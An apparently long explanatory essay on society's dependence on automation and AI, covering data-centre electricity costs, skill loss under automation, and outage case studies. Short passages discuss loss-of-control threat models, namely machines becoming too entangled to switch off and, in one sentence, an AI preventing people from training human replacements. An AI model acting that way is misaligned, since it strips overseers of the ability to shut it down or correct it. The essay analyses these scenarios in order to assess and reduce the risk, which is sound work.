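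Taxes can offset the difference in saving. Christiano points out that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than his example requires. With a return of 10%, the wealth of people who save 95% grows 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the other group's. If they start with half of all wealth, a yearly transfer of 0.2% of the other group's wealth would keep their share steady. People who save 25% would need a transfer of about 3.7%.

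A land tax is especially suitable because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. It therefore avoids Albrecht's objection that investors respond to capital taxes by building fewer machines. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest giving people land and permanent rights to energy, and barring them from selling either to AI systems. Without that ban, many would sell, since AI systems might be more patient and able to earn more from the same land. Governments could instead pay people an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. People would then be free to move, but they would again depend on the government to keep paying.

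### Data centres and electricity prices

AI already competes with households for electricity, on a small scale. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and sells a million megawatt-hours, so it has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours and the grid has capacity to spare, the price falls to $80. If the grid needs new plants and lines costing $50 million a year to supply the data centre, the price rises to $120 for everyone.

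Until recently, data centres seem to have lowered electricity rates in the United States more often than they raised them. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026) reports a study by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, which found that data centres modestly reduced average retail rates between 2015 and 2024. But E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper which found that rates rose slightly on average in a set of counties after their first data centre arrived. In 2025, retail prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation. Storrow's *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (2026) suggests that data centres may have begun to outgrow some regional grids that year.

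The best evidence of such a change comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The wholesale cost of power there rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 a year later, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Part of that cost is capacity payments, which power plants receive for promising to be available in a future year. These tripled, from $6.39 to $19.61 per megawatt-hour.

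Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent monitor of PJM's markets, calculated that the total would have been $103.40 without the effect of data centres on capacity prices. Data centres therefore added $11.11, which is more than half of the capacity cost but equal to only about 29% of the year's increase. Their true effect is probably larger, because the monitor's figure leaves out any effect they had on the price of the electricity itself and of transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). Even so, this evidence falls well short of supporting the claim in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) that data centres caused the whole of the first quarter's rise.

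Data centres were responsible for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four capacity auctions, or nearly half (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That is about $110 per year for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it. Some of the money pays for capacity to serve data centres that companies have not built and may never build.

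Households notice these costs when suppliers pass them on. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, from the consumer group Citizens Utility Board, Sherman (2026) reports that customers of the two main Illinois utilities pay 29% to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago. He attributes the increases largely to capacity auctions, but also says capacity makes up roughly a fifth of the supply charge. If that is its present share, capacity can account for at most 30 percentage points of a 50% increase, so other costs must have risen as well.

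### Water and land

Data centres use much less water than farms. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that generating their electricity took about 12 times as much. American farmers withdraw roughly 450 billion litres a day for irrigation. The data centres' direct use for the whole year therefore equals less than four hours of irrigation, and their total use, including electricity generation, equals about two days.

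A data centre can strain the water supply of a town with a shrinking aquifer even if data centres use only a small share of the country's water. One that evaporates 4 million litres a day uses about as much water as 13,000 Americans do at home. Cooling with chillers instead can reduce this water use, but it takes more electricity.

Competition for land is also local so far. Solar farms that supplied all the electricity the world's data centres used in 2024 would cover about 4,700 square kilometres, equal to 0.01% of the world's farmland. A farmer beside a good grid connection may still get an offer for the land that exceeds what any wheat crop could earn.

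### Rules to protect households

Several American states now try to make data centres pay for the equipment they need. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved. A company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85, so other customers wouldn't have to pay for idle power lines. Oregon put very large users into a separate price class. Texas required the largest new users to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, which protects households from blackouts more than from high prices.

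State rules like Ohio's don't stop a regional auction from raising prices. PJM's capacity price applies across state borders, so, as Sherman points out, a town that blocks a data centre can still end up paying for one that is hundreds of miles away. Monitoring Analytics would make data centres contract directly with power producers outside the auction, so that they would pay for the new capacity.

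In March 2026, after a public backlash over power bills, President Trump had leading technology companies promise to "pay their own way". According to Tom's Hardware, the grid operator PJM can still pass costs on to households despite this "ratepayer protection pledge", unless Congress passes a law requiring the federal energy regulator to stop it. In November, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from its demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and make the grid less reliable.

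## What dependence on machines is, and when it can be undone

A family could own good farmland, pay any electricity bill and still go hungry if machines did all the farming and then stopped. Property gives people a claim on what machines produce, but it doesn't help if the machines produce nothing. Here, people depend on a system if losing it would seriously harm them before a substitute was ready. To tell whether they do, we need to know how bad the loss would be, how soon the harm would begin, what could replace the system, and how long the replacement would take.

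| System | How bad is its loss? | When does harm begin? | Possible substitute | Time to bring it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A nuisance | At once | Another calculator, or pencil and paper | Minutes |
| Pacemaker, for a patient whose heart barely beats without it | Fatal | Seconds to minutes | External pacing by medical staff, then a new device | Minutes if help is close, otherwise too long |
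| City water system | Fatal if it lasts | Hours for hospitals, days for households | Pumps and valves worked by hand, tankers, bottled water | Hours to weeks |
| AI that plans a country's food deliveries | Fatal if it lasts | Days, once shops run out | Human planners, simpler software, or last week's delivery list | A day or two if the planners still work there, months if not |

These times are rough estimates, and the food planner is hypothetical. It is the most interesting case because the answer depends on what the country has kept, even when the AI is the same. If shops hold three days of food and experienced planners can take over in two, people will find some gaps on the shelves but will eat. If the delivery companies need 90 days to hire and train planners, the shops' stock will run out 87 days before the planners are ready.

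A country can therefore reduce its dependence by storing more food or by speeding up the fallback (the people, skills and equipment that can keep a service going when the automated system stops). The fallback can be much worse than the AI. Drivers could repeat last week's deliveries, which would send too much lettuce to one town and too little bread to another. This would work less well each week as harvests and orders changed, but it might keep people fed while the planners got organised.

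### Use, mutual need and control

People depend on something if losing it would seriously harm them, however often they use it. A teenager who watches videos for five hours a day would come to no serious harm if the app closed. Someone with a severe allergy may carry an adrenaline injector for ten years without using it, then die from a reaction because they left it at home. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much people depend on it.

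Dependence can also run both ways. City dwellers need farmers for food, and farmers need cities for income, fuel and tractor parts. Either side can hurt the other by ending this trade, so both have a reason to continue it. The need may still be unequal, since a grain farmer could eat from his own store for months while city shops emptied within days. In a closed loop of automated firms, the machines would need nothing from people. With nothing to withhold, people would have to own or control the machines to be safe.

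*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a definition of control as the human ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving an AI system. A patient may depend completely on a pacemaker that her cardiologist can reprogram at any time. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can escape everyone's control even though nobody needs it.

Dependence affects control mainly by making machines too disruptive to shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system and still hesitate because it has no workable alternative. The paper doesn't equate dependence alone with disempowerment, since people may still be able to change the system's goals or find another system.

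### From Butler to Joy

In 1863, a New Zealand newspaper published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. He thought machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people were spending more and more of their lives looking after machines. He proposed destroying every machine. If that was impossible, he wrote, the damage was already done and people's servitude had begun.

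Butler's test is a good test of dependence, but it doesn't establish servitude. People can't give up water either, but that doesn't make them its servants. To prove that machines were in charge, Butler also needed to show that people no longer decided what the machines did, and in 1863 people plainly still did.

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor argues that people would die out in six weeks if they lost all their machines, including knives and clothes, and the knowledge of how to make more. His argument depends on the loss of knowledge, because people who still had it could start rebuilding. The professor's countrymen then destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry. Butler was joking, but anyone who wants to undo dependence on machines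 has to say how far back to go.

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about repair. People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. Each person knows a small part of it and nobody understands the whole. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface. Later, when the music develops faults and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain, then get used to it. The apparatus that does the repairs is part of the Machine and has broken down too. When the Machine stops, the people underground die.

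Forster argues that a fallback is useless if it fails along with the system, and that slow decline may never give people a clear moment to act. But the story's ending depends on there being only one Machine. A second one with a different design, or a town that had kept its respirators, would have saved a lot of people.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted in *Wired* a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose mail bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski supposes that nobody hands power to machines on purpose, but that people accept the machines' decisions because these bring better results than their own. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make, and by then people depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

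The drift towards machine decisions is plausible, and it could happen without hostile machines or foolish people. The conclusion is less secure, because it depends on the assumptions that people would have to switch everything off at once and that any replacement would have to be equally complex. The old delivery list is a counterexample, at least for a few weeks.

### How fallbacks disappear

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). An operator who used to run a plant by hand now watches a computer run it. She takes over only when the computer can't handle a situation, so she gets the hardest situations with little practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by doing the job manually, which their successors would not have done.

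Better machines can make people more dependent on them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. With the least informative checker in the model, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative one, the organisation catches 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops giving staff routine practice, and they catch 21.5% when the checker fails.

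The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, which is the right choice on average. Even if staff never improved during an outage, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was out of action more than about 19% of the time. In the model, staff do improve, and the gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods. But an average is the wrong guide for a food or water supply, where one bad outage could do more harm than years of small errors.

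Staff can partly compensate by being more suspicious. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage. Retraining takes longer. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a tenth of the organisation's skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that always needs 100 skilled people would have to start with the equivalent of 137, because its existing skill fades three times before the training takes effect.

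Skills also disappear when experts retire and nobody has trained to replace them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff learn to judge difficult work by doing a lot of routine work, which is also what firms automate first. In their model

yearly change in expertise = *δ* × education^*γ* × practice^(1−*γ*) − *d* × expertise

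where *δ* is how fast people learn, *γ* is the weight of education relative to practice, and *d* is the fraction of expertise that fades each year. An hour in a simulator counts as some fraction of an hour of real practice.

If *γ* is one half and automation removes three quarters of all practice, expertise eventually falls by half, unless people get more education. With *d* at 10%, about two thirds of the original expertise would remain after ten years, so the early losses could be easy to miss. If people spent the lost hours in simulators that were 80% as good as real work, expertise would fall by only 8%. Catalini and colleagues assume this equation rather than estimating it from data. A firm that pays to train a junior may lose her to a competitor, so each firm has reason to leave the training to others.

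They also think checking will become the scarce part of production, because computing gets cheaper while human attention doesn't. Suppose an AI produces a bridge design for $50, and checking it takes $5,000 worth of an engineer's time. A firm that will spend only $1,000 on checking must either give up the design or use it unchecked, and competition favours using it. A second AI could check the design cheaply, but it may miss the same errors. Whenever an expert corrects a machine, she also creates training data that makes her less necessary, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse".

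The problem is smaller where results are easier to check than to produce. People who couldn't plan a country's food deliveries can still see whether the shops have food. They would find it much harder to tell whether the plan was running down reserves the country would need in a bad winter.

Skilled people also need equipment they can use. A water company might save money by installing electric valves without hand wheels, but its engineers couldn't operate them in a power cut, however well they remembered the old procedures. Growth can also leave a country without a human fallback, even if nobody loses any skill. Forty planners who can each arrange 100 deliveries a day can replace an AI that arranges 4,000. If the AI reorganises the network around small, frequent deliveries and arranges 100,000 a day, the country would need 1,000 planners or a return to the old network.

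### Do people lose skills when machines take over?

Evidence from aviation gives Bainbridge limited support. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and found that recent flying practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. The result doesn't show how much skill any pilot had lost, because the study didn't test the same pilots before and after a period of relying on automation, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways.

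The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

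The later group of patients was a little younger, which would lower the rate, but it also contained more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences may remain, and that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could greatly affect how much they found. Doctors may also have looked less carefully on days without AI, which would be a change in effort rather than a loss of skill.

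*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is roughly the same proportion as in the main result. A better reason for doubt is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the Polish study's, so only the changes over time can be compared.

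| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI, working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The apparent lasting gain for inexperienced doctors disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues took account of which doctor did each examination, since some doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The trial's results are also consistent with a loss among experienced doctors, as the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. AI also hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites another study, carried out at a single centre between 2021 and 2023, as encouraging. The review *Augmentation or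 erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

Experiments on chatbot users are larger but much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group 74%. This gap probably exaggerates the effect, because the screening removed weak participants from the control group but missed those in the AI group who had got their answers from the assistant. In a second experiment, with better screening and 585 people, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%.

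Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They scored 65%, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, a study using logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

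Longer studies give mixed results. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review several of them:

- Nearly 1,000 high-school students took part in a mathematics trial. Those with unrestricted AI got practice grades 48% higher than the control group but did 17% worse in the exam without it. A version that gave hints avoided most of the harm.
- In a trial with 52 software developers, those who learned a new programming library with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, and those without it 67%.
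- Over three months, 133 patent lawyers took part in a trial of AI for drafting. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers kept an advantage from having used it, while juniors on average had gained nothing.
- Customer-support agents who worked with an AI assistant kept part of their higher productivity when it went down.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* notes that the recent experiments in mathematics, reading and programming don't establish lasting skill loss. They are better evidence that people learn less when a machine does the exercise for them. Whether experts forget what they already know is still unclear. Because every expert eventually retires, failure to learn is probably the bigger worry for a society that plans to rely on machines for decades.

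### Can dependence become irreversible?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that dependence on AI could become permanent. In their account, firms hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, the same pressure that drives Critch's production web. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. They call this "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to the power grid, which nobody could shut off without immense harm.

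They give no data for this, and the comparison with the grid only partly supports their claim. Britain could not have shut down its coal power stations overnight in 2012, when they supplied about 40% of its electricity, but it closed the last one in 2024 after building other sources of power. It still depends on electricity. Likewise, a country might find it fairly easy to replace one AI system with another but very hard to go back to human planners.

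Even going back to human planners might be possible if the country did it slowly. It could divide itself into 20 regions and train enough people to take over two of them each year. The AI would keep feeding the other regions and could help teach the new planners. After ten years, people would be running the whole system. The country would have to start while the AI still worked, because once it failed, the shops would have only three days of food.

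Competition might still prevent a switch to human planning. If human planning made food 10% more expensive, shops in the first regions to switch would lose customers to shops in neighbouring regions, and voters might not see why they should pay more to guard against a failure that had never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give a good explanation of why nobody might choose to end their dependence on machines, which is different from being unable to end it.

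Dependence would be much closer to irreversible if human methods could no longer support the population. If machines fed 10 billion people and people working without them could feed only 6 billion, even a very slow withdrawal would cause famine unless the population shrank first. Dependence would also be much closer to irreversible if the AI, or whoever controlled it, prevented people from training replacements. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that claiming dependence is permanent requires separate evidence. A society that hasn't recovered after 20 years may still recover after 40.

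Their criterion is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people keep a nominal right to end it. They don't apply it to any real system, but a government could, by having human planners run one region's food deliveries for two weeks every year with the AI switched off. It would record how long the planners took to start and how many shops ran out of food. If the planners needed five days and the shops held food for three, the government would know it needed two more days of food or planners who could start sooner.

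Such a rehearsal would be easier than a real failure because the planners would know the date, neighbouring regions could send food, and the computers and phones would presumably still work. A better test would come without warning and also cut off any other services likely to fail with the AI.

Some industries already require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But the required practice may not cover the skill that matters. In 2016 government auditors found that the American aviation regulator had no process for ensuring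 that pilots who use automation stay proficient at flying by hand.

### Farming, electricity and strangers

One reply is that people have depended on others for things they can't do themselves for generations, and have mostly benefited. Few people in rich countries farm, and hardly anyone could generate their own electricity, make an antibiotic or repair a water main. People who grew all their own food were more self-sufficient, but one bad harvest could kill them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* accepts that delegation can be harmless when whoever takes over the task is reliable and people seldom need the skill they have given up.

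This is a good reason to think that dependence isn't bad in itself. A city dweller who spent her weekends practising subsistence farming in case the shops closed would probably be wasting her time. It would also be foolish to refuse a much safer water system just because fewer people knew how to run it by hand.

Dependence on farming has been safest where many separate farms grew different crops and customers could pay. In Ireland in the 1840s, around a third of the population relied on potatoes, largely of a single variety. When disease destroyed the crop, about a million people died, even though merchants went on exporting grain. Most of the victims couldn't afford the food that remained.

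The reply also leaves out another difference between depending on strangers and depending on machines. When most people stopped farming, the remaining farmers still knew how to farm, and they needed customers for their livelihood. Someone who wanted to learn could ask one. If machines did all the farming, there might be no farmer left to ask, and the machines would not depend on customers for a livelihood. A country could address part of this problem by using several unrelated AI systems and paying a few thousand people to keep farming and planning deliveries by hand. That would cost very little in a rich automated economy, but somebody would have to keep paying for it through decades when it never seemed necessary.

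## Food, power and water when automated systems fail

When an automated system stops, how soon people run short of power, water or food depends on the reserves and skilled staff that suppliers have kept. Water and food supplies both depend on electricity, so a long power cut soon affects them too.

### From the power station to the shelf

The grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must match their output to demand from second to second. Turbine governors do this automatically, and protective relays disconnect a damaged line in about a tenth of a second, much faster than a person could. Control-room staff choose which stations run. If their computers fail, they can phone the stations and send crews to operate the breakers (large switches) at substations.

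A waterworks uses electricity to pump water from a river or well, clean it and lift it to a tower or hilltop reservoir. Gravity then takes it to the tap, so water keeps flowing for a while after the pumps stop. People on the upper floors of tall buildings lose water sooner because their buildings need their own pumps.

Supermarkets keep little food in the back room. Their tills record each sale, software orders replacements, and a warehouse sends a lorry. The table gives rough figures for each step. These figures vary widely between countries and companies.

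| Step | What runs automatically | What people can do by hand | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Matching output to demand, disconnecting faulty lines | Work breakers, restart power stations in stages | Seconds of power, about 8 hours of battery for substation controls |
| Waterworks | Pumps, filters, chlorine dosing | Run the pumps and add chlorine, if there is power | 1 to 3 days of generator fuel, weeks of chemicals |
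| Water tower | Refilling | Open and close valves | About a day at normal use |
| Warehouse and lorries | Stock records, order picking, routes | Load from printed lists and drive | Days to weeks of food, days of fuel |
| Supermarket | Ordering, payments, refrigeration | Take cash and order by phone | About 4 hours for chilled food, 2 days for frozen, several days for dry |

Emergency reserves depend on one another. A waterworks with three days of diesel can last longer if a lorry brings more, but the depot needs electricity to pump the diesel into the lorry. Repair crews need phones to coordinate, and many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. A long power cut can therefore use up several reserves at about the same time.

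Farms have similar needs. *Nutrient supply and adequacy of macro- and micronutrients from Swedish agricultural production* says that Swedish farmers rely on inputs such as fertiliser, fuel, imported feed and spare parts, and that processing and delivering food also takes electricity, transport and digital systems. It warns that a severe crisis could substantially reduce the food people can get even if farms could still produce as much.

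### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies to cut power to about 225,000 customers. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, an American programme on industrial control system security.

The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery by wiping computers, disabling the devices that carried commands to substations and scheduling backup power supplies to switch off, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. In one case they also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*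 (2016).

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. At one of them, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations went offline and 80,000 customers lost power at about 3:30 p.m., and everyone was reconnected by 6:56 p.m., SANS reported. The control systems took much longer to repair, and two months later all three companies were still running under constraints.

This is good evidence that a manual fallback can work even when attackers have damaged the automation. But the attack affected only a small part of Ukraine's grid. If 25 crews could each restore two substations an hour, they would need one hour for 50 substations but 100 hours for 5,000, and by then most water towers would be empty.

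### When the repair is the bottleneck

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update called for a 21st item of data, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20, so the program read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

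CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed again each time they started, before they could receive a correction. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. At ten minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million would take one person about 700 years of full-time work. Most organisations recovered within days because they had many technicians, but Delta Air Lines still cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

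Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a different problem in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of a widely used database. One program writes lists of addresses, and three copies of another program put the lists into use, so that the service keeps working if a copy fails. One copy, running unusually slowly, replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no addresses. None of the copies could then install a new list.

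Engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and finished correcting the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours. Full recovery took another 12 hours. So many servers were trying to reconnect that their requests expired before the system could process them, and the servers had to try again. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented cautiously before they slowed the incoming work and restarted some machines. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers turned off part of that system.

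The AWS outage affected services such as Slack and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use them, though changes reached some of the copies late.

### AI outages in 2026

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all had problems on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error in 34 minutes but had another period of errors later. Grok's longest confirmed incident lasted three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

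The companies haven't confirmed a common cause, but SpaceXAI said that an outage at its Memphis computing centre had affected companies that use its computers. A customer who pays for two AI services may have less protection against outages than she thinks, because both could run on the same computers.

Other failures in 2026 had more ordinary causes. According to OpenAI, an incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT twice on 25 July, for less than an hour each time. Microsoft's *Azure status history* records that the company's cloud AI service began to recover from a failure in May, then failed again because of a surge of repeated requests. This resembles the second stage of the AWS outage. It also suggests that automatic fallbacks between AI companies are risky, since suddenly moving one company's customers to another could overload the second.

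The longest of these incidents was in March, when GPT-5.2 was less available in seven of Microsoft's regions for about 20 hours, according to Pingoru's *Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI) incident* (2026). Most people affected by an AI outage can wait or do the work themselves, because AI has only recently taken over part of that work.

### When people are too slow

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the best argument here for more automation. It began with high voltage rather than a shortage of power. Voltage tends to rise when lines carry less electricity, and generators disconnect themselves if it gets too high. The generators that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it further and caused more generators to disconnect.

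According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, Spain lost about 2,000 megawatts of generation in three steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Four seconds later, its lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The automatic defence plans reduced demand, which is the right response to a shortage of power, but they couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

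Spain had coils called shunt reactors that lower the voltage, and operators connected them manually. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some of them during earlier periods of low voltage. They had no time to connect the rest. Many wind and solar plants also ran in a mode that didn't respond to changes in voltage, and some generators' automatic protection had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Faster automatic control would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough, because the panel found several interacting causes.

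Restoring power took much longer than losing it. Operators restarted power stations that can start without outside electricity, imported power from France and Morocco, and reconnected the grid in stages. They had restored Portugal's transmission grid by shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

| Failure | Fallback | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Crews and manual switching | Hours for power, months for normal control |
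| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Paper records in some places, manual repair of computers | Mostly days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | None fast enough to prevent the blackout, but power stations and neighbours that could help restart the grid | About 12 to 16 hours |
| AWS, 2025 | Copies in other regions, for customers who had them | About 14.5 hours |
| AI services, September 2026 | Waiting, doing the work without AI or using another service | About half an hour to 3.6 hours |

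Automation may well prevent far more failures than it causes. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of addresses for the affected database alone, and people could hardly update them all by hand. Outages get more attention than successful automation, so a list of famous failures makes automation look worse than it is.

An automated system that is down less on average can still be more dangerous if its outages last longer. Suppose a waterworks run by hand has ten one-hour outages a year, while an automated one has a single 100-hour outage every century. The automated works is down for only a tenth as long on average. But a tower that holds a day's water would cover every one of the short outages and run dry about a quarter of the way through the long one. The town would be best off with the automated works and some way to get through 100 hours without it.

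### How much food could grow without industry?

A worldwide loss of electricity would be far worse than any of these outages. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much it would reduce harvests. Some of the researchers work with ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after global disasters. The possible causes they consider are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home. Recovery could be slow because large transformers take 12 to 24 months to make.

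One statistical model uses maps of crop yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil to estimate how yields differ between places that use more or less of each input. It then predicts what would happen if farmers everywhere lost those inputs.

In the first year, farmers still have fuel, because stocks would include about 147 million tonnes of diesel and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser factories have stopped, leaving only a surplus equal to about 12% of a normal year's use, and the model assumes a similar cut in pesticides. Electric irrigation pumps no longer work. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, so they use cattle for ploughing and manure.

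| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

North America and Oceania lose almost half their yields in the second phase, and some areas, including parts of Central Europe, lose up to 75%. Africa loses less, about 26% on average, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs.

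The world might still grow enough food after these losses. People now eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops directly, and most of the rest feeds animals. If every crop lost 45% and people ate nearly everything that was left, they would have about as many calories from crops as now, though very little meat or milk. But much of the food would be far from the people who needed it. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the food trade as resilient to small disruptions but vulnerable to large ones. The world's food reserves last only about four to seven months, so even the first bad harvest would matter a great deal.

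Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger. Their model leaves out seed supplies, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge. Most maize farmers, for example, buy hybrid seed from companies that would probably have stopped producing it. The model also assumes that farmers can get tools and that some transport still works. It matches the data reasonably well but overestimates the lowest yields and predicts that rice would grow better without pesticides, which is hard to believe.

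It is also doubtful that cattle could do the ploughing. The world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 300 million of them, at one animal for every 5 hectares. There are more than a billion cattle, but few have ever pulled a plough, and few farmers in rich countries know how to train them.

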